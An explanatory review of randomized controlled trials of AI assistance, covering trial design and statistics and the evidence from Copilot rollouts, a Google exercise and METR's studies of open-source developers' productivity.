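# Randomized trials with human participants as slow evidence in AI research

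## What a randomized trial of AI assistance measures

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to receive a treatment or not, so that they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment. In a trial of AI assistance, the treatment is usually access to a system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and the control group works without it.

Most published evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score a model without any human user. The score measures how well the model does those tasks, but not how having the model affects a programmer or a student, which also depends on what they ask it, whether they notice its mistakes, and how well they would have managed alone. A team can run an old benchmark on a new model in hours, whereas a trial of a new model needs a new group of participants.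 For their study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of language models. One recalled reviewers asking why the team had not tried some other model as well, and said of the trial, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in what people achieve because of AI access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word because it presupposes an improvement. The word remains in use in AI policy, and it does little harm if readers remember that uplift can be zero or negative.

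### The comparison nobody can observe

Take one developer and one week of work. She would finish some number of tasks with AI and some number without it, and the difference is her uplift. Nobody can measure it, since she lives through that week only once. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, start from this gap: each person has two potential outcomes, and a researcher sees at most one. What a researcher can estimate is the average over a group:

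average effect = E[Y with AI] − E[Y without AI]

Y is the outcome, here tasks finished, and E is the average over everyone in the study. For each of the two averages, we observe the outcomes of only some participants, because some work with the AI and the rest work without it.

If people choose whether to use an AI, comparing users with non-users can give a misleading estimate of its effect. Suppose the AI does nothing, half of developers finish 12 tasks a week and half finish 8, and only the faster half use it. Users then finish 50% more tasks than non-users. If the AI is assigned at random instead, each arm gets roughly the same mix of fast and slow developers, both arms average about 10 tasks, and the false gain disappears. Random assignment also tends to balance traits nobody recorded, such as motivation or sleep, so the control arm's results can stand in for what the AI arm would have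 done without the AI. Athey and Imbens state this more exactly. If each person's outcomes with and without the AI are fixed and only the assignment is random, the difference between the two arms' averages, averaged over all possible assignments, equals the true average effect.

A single random assignment can still give a misleading estimate by chance. Athey and Imbens show how to assess this with a trial of a job programme with 445 participants, in which the treated group later earned about $1,790 more on average than the control group. They assume that the programme changed nobody's earnings, reshuffle the labels "treated" and "control" many times on a computer, and count how often a gap at least that large appears. It appears in 0.44% of reshuffles, and this share is the p-value. A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually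 at the 95% level.

Kelly and colleagues want new claims about the effects of AI to meet a p-value threshold of 0.5% rather than the customary 5%, because early studies set precedents for a young field. They also want researchers to preregister, which means posting a dated record of the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, a team that measures eight outcomes can publish only the two that came out well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a draft protocol with volunteers and concluded instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should aim for a rich description of how people use the system. Description helps explain a result, but a close account of a dozen users cannot separate the AI's contribution from luck, and some decisions depend on that distinction.

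### What the coin flip assigns

Researchers can randomize tasks, people, teams or whole firms, and they pay for each choice in a different way.

When a trial randomizes tasks, each person does some with AI and some without it. Differences in skill between people then mostly cancel out, and a small group can supply many observations. But what someone learns from the AI on one task carries over to later tasks without it. Slow effects, such as loss of skill, affect both kinds of task equally, so they don't show up in the comparison.

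Randomizing people suits the way companies hand out software. For the experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms that could buy at most 300 licences for M365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs, and that agreed to assign at least 50 of them to workers at random. Differences between workers add noise to this kind of comparison. If a licensed worker passes a useful template to an unlicensed one, the control group improves too and the measured gap shrinks. The potential outcomes calculation assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's results, which is hard to guarantee when people work together.

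Randomizing teams keeps most of the sharing inside one arm, but it makes the estimate less precise, because members of a team resemble each other. In the extreme case, a thousand workers in 20 teams provide little more information than 20 independent observations. Athey and Imbens advise treating the team averages as the main data. Kelly and colleagues note that researchers overstate a result's certainty when they randomize individuals whose teams share information and then analyse them as if they were independent.

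A trial would have to randomize whole firms to measure what happens when a company reorganizes itself around AI. Few companies would let chance decide whether they reorganize, and companies differ enormously in size. Athey and Imbens describe the extreme case, in which one cluster (here, a firm) is larger than all the others combined. Everyone in that cluster ends up in the same arm, so the average effect per person is very hard to estimate precisely, although a precise estimate of the average effect per cluster may still be possible.

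### Being offered AI and using it

A trial can randomize who is offered AI, but it rarely randomizes who uses it. In the Copilot experiment, use among workers with a licence peaked at 55% when they first got access and then declined modestly.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone offered the AI and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Random assignment makes these two groups comparable. Users and non-users are not comparable in this way, because people who accept an offer differ from those who ignore it. Dropping the people who ignored the offer from the analysis causes the same problem.

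The effect on actual users takes one more step. Suppose that workers with an offer produce 8% more than workers without one, and that 40% of the first group use AI against 10% of the second. The offer has raised adoption by 30 percentage points. If it works only by getting people to use the AI, the whole gain comes from those 30 workers in every hundred:

effect on those the offer induced to adopt = 8% ÷ 0.30 ≈ 27%

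The calculation depends on that "if". If the licences came with a training day that raised everyone's output by 2% on its own, only 6 of the 8 points would be due to the AI, and the right answer would be 20%. The method also assumes that the offer didn't discourage anyone from using AI who would otherwise have used it. The 27% applies only to people who used AI because of the offer, not to the 10% who would have used it anyway. It is a percentage of the control arm's average output, which may differ from what the people who took up AI because of the offer produced before. Dividing by 0.30 also magnifies the uncertainty, so an 8% effect known to within 3 points either way becomes a 27% effect known to within about 10.

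*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, makes this adjustment by using the random assignment of access to estimate the effect of use. The paper states the condition that access must affect outcomes only through use. A company deciding whether to buy licences for everybody needs the intention-to-treat effect, since some of its staff won't use the tool. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) points out that the effect on users is more useful to a firm that has strong training or reassigns idle licences. Kelly and colleagues recommend the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the effect on users as a check.

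Neither figure measures how people would do once they had become much better at using AI, which safety researchers often want to know. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies conflate this with how people do now. Another thought that a complete novice might show little uplift today and a good deal after six months of practice. Participants in a trial do their own elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and practice to bring out what a model can do.

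### The steps of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks in a biology laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet plus chatbots.

1. Design (can be compressed). The team settles the question, the unit, the control condition and the main outcome, and preregisters them. Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial before participants began, and their detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which arm.
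2. Pilot (partly). Volunteers try the tasks so that the team can see what breaks. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues suggested AI agents as extra pilot participants, which might expose a loophole or a brittle task. They are a poor guide to how hard people will find the work. Even human pilots misled Hong and colleagues, who on the second day had to add an easier pass mark for a pipetting task.
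3. Ethics review and consent (only by the reviewers). An independent board checks the protocol, and participants agree in writing. Kelly and colleagues want participants to know that AI is involved and that the researchers log what they type, and they suggest offering the control arm the AI afterwards.
4. Recruitment (partly, with money). Hong and colleagues needed adults around Boston who could attend for the whole study and had at most two weeks of relevant bench experience. An interviewee studying legal work settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Those who consent may also differ from those who decline, a selection effect that randomization does nothing to cure, since it only balances the people who turn up. Assignment to the arms follows. An independent statistician did it in the biology trial, using a public source of random numbers.
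5. Fieldwork (cannot be compressed). Participants came for 39 sessions of four hours. Extra staff or participants would not have shortened this, because a thousand people working for one day do not show what one person can learn in eight weeks. The cells that participants had to grow through three successive transfers also divide at their own pace.
6. Blind scoring (can be compressed). People who do not know which arm a piece of work came from assess it. Couriers collected samples under coded labels, and staff mixed the two arms' samples before testing them.
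7. Analysis (can be compressed). Hong and colleagues had written the code before they unblinded the data. They counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished, in keeping with the intention-to-treat principle.

Paskov and colleagues note that rigorous trials of long tasks can take months or years from design to result, and the AI may change in the meantime.

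### Threats that come with AI

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached, in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so their accounts come mostly from universities and independent institutes in the United States. Kelly and colleagues published their 33 guidelines partly in response to the problems the interviewees described. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

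Practitioners' most visible worry is that people in the control arm will use AI. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations, warn about AI use after hours and about participants who share what they know. If AI helps, and a tenth of the control arm uses it as much as the AI arm does, the measured effect shrinks by about a tenth. Hong and colleagues issued their own laptops, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and kept the arms in separate rooms. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use. Leaving them out changed no conclusion, but others may have used AI without admitting it. Some practitioners offer an amnesty at the end of a trial to encourage participants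 to admit AI use. Rewards for good performance make the problem worse because they give the control arm a motive to cheat.

A fair control arm is hard to define, because search engines now include AI answers and programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. Readers can learn little from an uplift figure unless they know which tools the control arm was allowed to use.

Models also change while a study is running. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same publicly available model had begun refusing far more requests than before, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Of the nine problems in their study, Paskov and colleagues class only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in older trials. It does the most harm when some participants get the new version and others the old one. Hong and colleagues gave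 the whole AI arm each new model when it was released, including GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the study ended. The comparison between the arms is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models over eight weeks rather than of any single model. Developers could prevent this problem by keeping a fixed version available for the length of a study.

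Participants know whether they have the AI, so blind scoring keeps the graders' expectations out of the data but not the participants' own. Kelly and colleagues note that control participants may lose heart, which inflates the apparent effect, or work harder to prove a point, which shrinks it. Novelty may temporarily improve the AI arm's results. Paskov and colleagues let researchers decide whether such expectations are a nuisance or part of what they are studying. An employer can reasonably want them in the estimate, since its own staff will have them too. They are a bigger problem for anyone using the same estimate to measure what the model can do.

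## Coding trials: set tasks and workplace rollouts

Programming suits randomized trials because computers already record much of the work. Automated tests show when a program works, and the software in which a company keeps its code logs what each developer contributes. Between 2022 and 2024 researchers used two designs. Some timed every participant on the same short exercise, and others analysed data from companies that had given an AI assistant to a random part of their staff. In the best-known exercise, an AI assistant cut working time by 56%, while in the company rollouts users completed about 26% more work. Those tools mostly suggested code as a developer typed, so the numbers are out of date, but the reasons the two results differ still matter for newer trials.

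### Ninety-five freelancers and a web server

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. Most of the team worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. They hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot and a one-minute introductory video.

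Every participant had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server answers a browser's request for a web page, but this one only had to read the text of a request and return the text of a response, without using a network. Participants started from a skeleton file and could see the twelve automated tests that their program had to pass. Timing began when they copied the files and ended when a version passed all twelve tests. The control arm could search the web as usual. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes.

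Participants who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, against 161 minutes for finishers in the control arm, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The averages leave out the people who never finished, about 10 with Copilot and 15 without. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the finishers in the two arms are alike, and nobody knows how long the others would have taken. Afterwards, participants in both arms estimated how much Copilot had helped or would have helped them, and on average they said 35%.

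*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that its sources repeated this productivity number more than any other. Other short exercises gave similar results. The review mentions one that the consultancy McKinsey ran with more than forty of its own developers, and *Dear Diary* (2024) cites a 42% gain on programming tasks at ANZ Bank.

### A harder exercise at Google

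Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from Peng and colleagues' exercise and looked for a task closer to their own engineers' daily work. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 96 full-time Google software engineers and trained them all on three AI features in the company's code editor. One completed code as the engineer typed, one adjusted pasted code to fit its new place, and one turned plain-language requests into edits. Half the engineers then did the task with the features on, and half with them off.

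Participants started with ten files and 474 lines of code that none of them knew. They had to add a service that logged messages from an imaginary product to Google's internal storage, which meant changing the build files, the data structures and the tests. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded at least five hours a day, against 28% of the other group, and heavy coders were generally faster. The estimated time saved is 26% without adjusting for this imbalance and 21% after adjusting for it and for seniority. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. It is wide because individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and 96 people aren't enough to average out differences that large. Paradis and colleagues concede that they were evaluating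 their own employer's tools, which nobody outside Google could use.

### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments that companies had run while deciding whether to adopt Copilot, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They counted completed pull requests. A pull request is a developer's proposal to merge code into the shared product, which colleagues usually review first.

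Microsoft randomized 1,746 developers in September 2022, some individually and some by team, and told the chosen half about Copilot by email. Accenture randomized 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023, trained the chosen group and asked managers to encourage them to use Copilot. The third company, an anonymous electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its developers in autumn 2023 but randomized the dates, so some teams got Copilot up to six weeks before others.

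At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the experiment ended in April, earlier than planned, because people in the control arm wanted Copilot too. Over the first 29 weeks, the developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control arm, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.8 percentage points.

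That is the intention-to-treat effect. To get the estimate for users, we divide it by the difference in adoption between the arms, which the published figures imply was about 17.6 percentage points on average over those weeks:

effect on users = 3.9% ÷ 0.176 ≈ 22%

standard error = 3.8 points ÷ 0.176 ≈ 22 points

On either scale the estimate is about as large as its standard error, and a tool with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. At Accenture, where training and managers' encouragement raised adoption much faster, the same step only doubles the numbers, from 9.4% to 18.7%.

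Cui and colleagues got a more precise estimate by including the months after the control arm gained access, when the original group was still ahead in adoption, and by giving more weight to weeks when the adoption gap was larger. At Microsoft, this cut the standard error from 22 points to 13. If Copilot improved during the experiment, though, the weighted estimate mostly describes the version available when the gap was widest, around March 2023.

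| Company | Developers analysed | More pull requests among users | Standard error (points) | Weight in the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The pooled figure weights each company by the precision of its estimate. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has almost no influence on the result, because its treatment and control groups differed for only a few weeks. The well-known 26% estimate therefore comes mostly from Microsoft, and its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

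Accenture also ran an earlier trial, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the developers who stayed, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot users made 39% fewer pull requests. The standard error is 37 points, and the data on who was using Copilot are poor. Including this trial lowers the pooled gain from 26% to 21%. The companies had not preregistered any of these experiments, so it helps that the appendix includes the unfavourable one.

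Cui and colleagues warn managers against forecasting from early figures such as the 3.9%, because adoption kept rising. By January 2024, 76% of the Microsoft developers who got the early offer had tried the tool, as had 64% of the former control arm.

### Why the figures differ

The headline figures make the two designs look closer than they are, because one measures time per task and the other tasks per week. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do about 2.3 tasks in the time that one used to take, a rise of 126%. Conversely, 26% more pull requests in an unchanged working week means less time for each one:

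time saved per pull request = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 21%

On this scale the rollouts agree almost exactly with the Google exercise, and the web server result differs from both. Some of this pattern may be due to chance. The interval for the rollouts becomes roughly 6% to 32% less time, which overlaps with the low end of Peng and colleagues' range.

If the gap is real, Cui and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that coding is only part of a developer's job. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gap. If coding took up about 37% of the working week, and Copilot cut coding time by 56% but did nothing for meetings, planning or review, pull requests would rise by 26%. But this cannot explain the Google result, because that trial timed only the exercise and the saving was still just 21%.

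Paradis and colleagues think the results differ mainly because of the participants. Peng and colleagues recruited freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, with very varied experience, while Google's participants were employees working in a familiar environment. The tools and tasks also differed. Peng and colleagues' task was to write a simple web server, a standard exercise with many published examples, and coding assistants tend to do best on work that resembles their training data. The Google task depended on the company's own conventions. Separating these explanations would take a trial that gave the same people both kinds of task.

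Peng and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced programmers, and at Microsoft the gains were larger for newer staff, but Paradis and colleagues saw hints that more experienced programmers gained more. All three patterns are too uncertain to establish who benefits most.

### What the two designs leave out

A set task gives every participant the same clear goal, which makes timing precise, but it also removes much of what makes software work slow. The web server had no existing product that a careless change could break, no colleague reviewed the result, and participants didn't have to find out what a customer wanted or decide whether the feature was worth building. The Google task included some unfamiliar code, but it still had a definite end and had to fit into three hours. A passing test is also weak evidence of quality, which neither team examined. Borg (2025) is a partial exception,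 since new participants in that trial extended code that others had written with or without AI.

A rollout includes all of this, but its measure of output is crude, because a pull request can be a one-line correction or a large new feature. Microsoft's developers completed about 0.9 a week and Accenture's about 0.13, partly because Accenture's code goes into clients' live systems and passes through more checks. Cui and colleagues therefore compare percentage changes within each company. This accounts for differences between companies, but not for changes the AI causes in how developers divide up their work. For example, a developer who starts splitting each feature into two pull requests doubles the count without producing more.

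The counts are also very noisy. In most weeks most developers completed no pull requests, while one developer at Microsoft recorded 892 in a single week. Cui and colleagues capped the extreme values, but the remaining variation is much of the reason the intervals are so wide even with nearly 5,000 people.

Their other measures give mixed evidence on quality. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests from Copilot users. At Accenture, Copilot users compiled their code 92% more often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded, which would be consistent with accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they work. More code also gives colleagues more to review, and a count of pull requests doesn't include that extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used data from 718 firms without random assignment, found that review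 times rose after firms adopted coding agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains in coding only partly reached released software.

### Trials of coding agents

A coding agent edits files itself, while the user mostly writes plain-language prompts and reviews the result. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) described studies of agents as still scarce in January 2026. Several randomized trials now exist, but some compare an agent with a weaker AI rather than with unaided work.

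RDEL's newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarises a trial with 20 experienced Copilot users. Each participant tried realistic tasks with Copilot and with the agent OpenHands, in random order. They completed 60% correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. All Hands AI, one of the two institutions that ran the study, makes OpenHands. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their code less well. Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because people assigned to work without AI often use ChatGPT anyway.

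A much larger set-task trial has no published results yet. According to *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), a Stanford team randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company in August 2026 to work with no AI, Copilot with a small Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of small and large Claude models. Participants had one day to add features to an internal application whose source code had never been online. They worked from formal specifications for half the day, and for the other half had to work out the requirements themselves from transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague, which is a part of the job that set tasks usually omit.

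The comparison between weaker and stronger models is also unusual. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomized field experiments in this area compare having AI with not having it, so they can't show what a better model adds. Two choices will affect how to read the Stanford results. The team removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the trial leaves out work that AI can already do alone and may understate the gain on an ordinary mix of tasks. Staff who don't code always get AI, so the trial doesn't measure their score without it, and the analysis sets that score to zero by assumption.

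The closest thing to a workplace rollout of an agent involved researchers who write code rather than software developers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for finishing a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications or may stall. Access also changed behaviour less than one might expect, with 34% of the group using AI to clean data, against 25% of the control group.

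Control groups have become harder to keep as the tools have improved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that timing became unreliable when people ran several agents at once. Companies have a similar difficulty, since a control group now means taking away tools that staff already use. The Indian company in the Stanford trial removed everyone's AI tools for the experiment without advance notice.

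## Trials on developers' own tasks and the loss of the control group

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to time developers on real work instead of set exercises, without relying on counts of pull requests. Developers wrote down each task from their own work before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. METR ran this design in early 2025 and again from August 2025. By the later run, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and in November 2026 METR published a pilot that didn't require anyone to work without it.

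### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. Between February and June 2025, the developers worked on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

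Each developer listed bug fixes and new features that the project needed, and split anything longer than about two hours into parts. For every task, they forecast how long it would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI. When the coin allowed it, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they expected no help from it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate this:

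change in time = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time with AI forbidden] − 1

A positive number means that developers were slower with AI. The simple averages gave a 34% increase, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were a little harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

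log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 if not. Developers made the forecast before the coin flip that decided this, so the flip couldn't influence it, and the forecast accounts for much of the variation in size between tasks. The estimated change in time, e^β − 1, was +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%), so tasks took longer when AI was allowed.

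The slowdown was unexpected. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists, who on average predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts, who on average predicted 38%. The slowdown also contrasted with the high scores models were getting on coding benchmarks.

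### Why they might have been slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, subgroups of the data and 143 hours of hand-labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and the other ten stayed unclear.

Five factors likely caused the slowdown. Developers overestimated the AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that it could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task where they rated themselves expert. The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI's output worse. The output was also unreliable in general. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, much of what developers knew about their projects wasn't written down. One developer described a line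 of code that had to stay for compatibility with older data in an unusual case, which the model had no information about.

The six explanations they rejected include some obvious suspicions about the experiment. Developers used AI when they weren't supposed to in only 3 of 54 recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% using times from the recordings and 24% using times that developers reported. Developers who finished everything assigned to them were 21% slower with AI. All of these subgroups are small, though, and Becker and colleagues treat the explanations as suggestions rather than findings.

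A common objection is that the participants hadn't learned to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before the trial, although nearly all had used chatbots. Developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Only one developer had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. After the paper came out, another developer told the team that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. This person was slower with AI, and adding their tasks moves the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to about zero. Two developers are too few to tell whether a few hundred hours of practice would have helped, so the objection still stands for expert users.

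The trial had only 16 developers, but it randomized their tasks, which gives it 246 observations. Its confidence interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks got AI, but not in which developers signed up. When Becker and colleagues also resampled the developers, the interval became somewhat wider, and since the main interval starts at +2%, it doesn't have to widen much to reach zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result wasn't produced by a couple of unusual people. The trial is reasonably good evidence about these developers on these projects in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about people who write new programs from scratch or work on code they don't know, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to them.

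One participant, who maintains a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, described the slowdown. The developer spent about 31 hours over a month of weekends on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Cursor's agent kept ignoring the project's conventions for writing tests, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so the developer had to repeatedly check its work and refine the prompt. A batch of tests that should have taken an hour took four hours and twenty minutes. The developer enjoyed trying to get the agent to do everything more than typing out near-identical tests, but didn't think it was faster. The developer didn't attribute the slowdown to inexperience, because the agent was easy to learn. Running several agents in parallel on different tasks seemed a more promising way to save time.

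### Felt speed and measured speed

In a later post about how it presented the trial, METR says it considered leading with the developers' misjudgement instead of the slowdown, because the evidence for the misjudgement is stronger. If the true effect was at the bottom of the interval, with tasks taking 2% longer, the developers' belief that they had saved 20% would still be wrong by 22 percentage points, and if AI had made no difference, it would be wrong by 20.

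The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they ranked the tasks sensibly. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest savings.

Some developers may have confused ease with speed. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which may be sensible for people who find it pleasant, even if it slows them down a little. Participants in the 2022 web server trial, however, underestimated their speed-up, so survey answers can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount.

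### The follow-up with 57 developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and newer codebases. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) kept the same design but paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

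| Developers | Period | Number | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | From August 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's estimates are changes in time, so its "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers means that they took 18% less time with AI, though it sounds like a slowdown. The review *Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for this group as essentially unchanged since the original trial, apparently because of the minus sign, but it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

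Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' interval overlaps with the original one only between +2% and +9%, which suggests something had changed. But six of the original sixteen developers are missing from the later group, the pay was lower, and the developers may have picked different tasks. METR believes, largely from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

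### Who stayed away, and which tasks

METR distrusts the data mainly because many developers would no longer accept the control condition. A growing share declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer in the original trial had already said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another round for this reason. A participant in the follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People who feel that way probably benefit most from the tools, and METR has little data on them.

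Developers who did take part could still withhold tasks they wanted to use AI for. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours alone.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only divides up the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts the time to 95 minutes on six ordinary tasks and to 40 minutes on the other four, which suit it well.

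| Tasks the developer submits | Total minutes without AI | Total minutes with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | −27% |
| Six ordinary, one that suits AI | 700 | 610 | −13% |
| Six ordinary only | 600 | 570 | −5% |

If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that suit AI, a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 13%, when the saving across all of their work is 27%. Recruiting a thousand developers who behave in the same way would make the 13% estimate more precise but no closer to 27%.

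Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. METR found that a few were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mainly dropped the slow ones, the control tasks they finished would be quicker on average than the full set, and the trial would again underestimate the benefit of AI.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made all of this worse, since developers got less for work they found tedious. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it can't separate the two effects because both pay and expectations changed between the trials.

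Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of attention. If it would have taken an hour without AI, the developer could honestly report either no saving or a saving of two thirds. The design from early 2025 had worked because an hour on a task mostly meant an hour of the developer's attention. Now some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

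The two conditions also didn't always end with the same product, because some developers wrote more tests or documentation with AI, or wrote code of a different quality. Others said agents had led them to take on different kinds of work. When someone attempts a task only because AI has made it easy, using AI may save many hours over doing it by hand, but the result may still be worth little. This is one reason METR (2026) asked about gains in value and speed separately in a later survey of AI users.

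### How large the bias could be

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound, but adds that the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The blogger TFD (2026) tried to quantify this bias with the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Tasks took about 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, 12% less when developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% less otherwise. The developer who benefited most took an estimated 25% less time.

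TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most. This raises the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise and deliberately chose values that lean towards a large effect. The survey doesn't support the assumption that half the tasks were missing, because it found that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks, and nobody counted the tasks. But the missing tasks could have had larger savings than any in the data. The developer who would have needed 20 hours instead of two described a saving of 90%.

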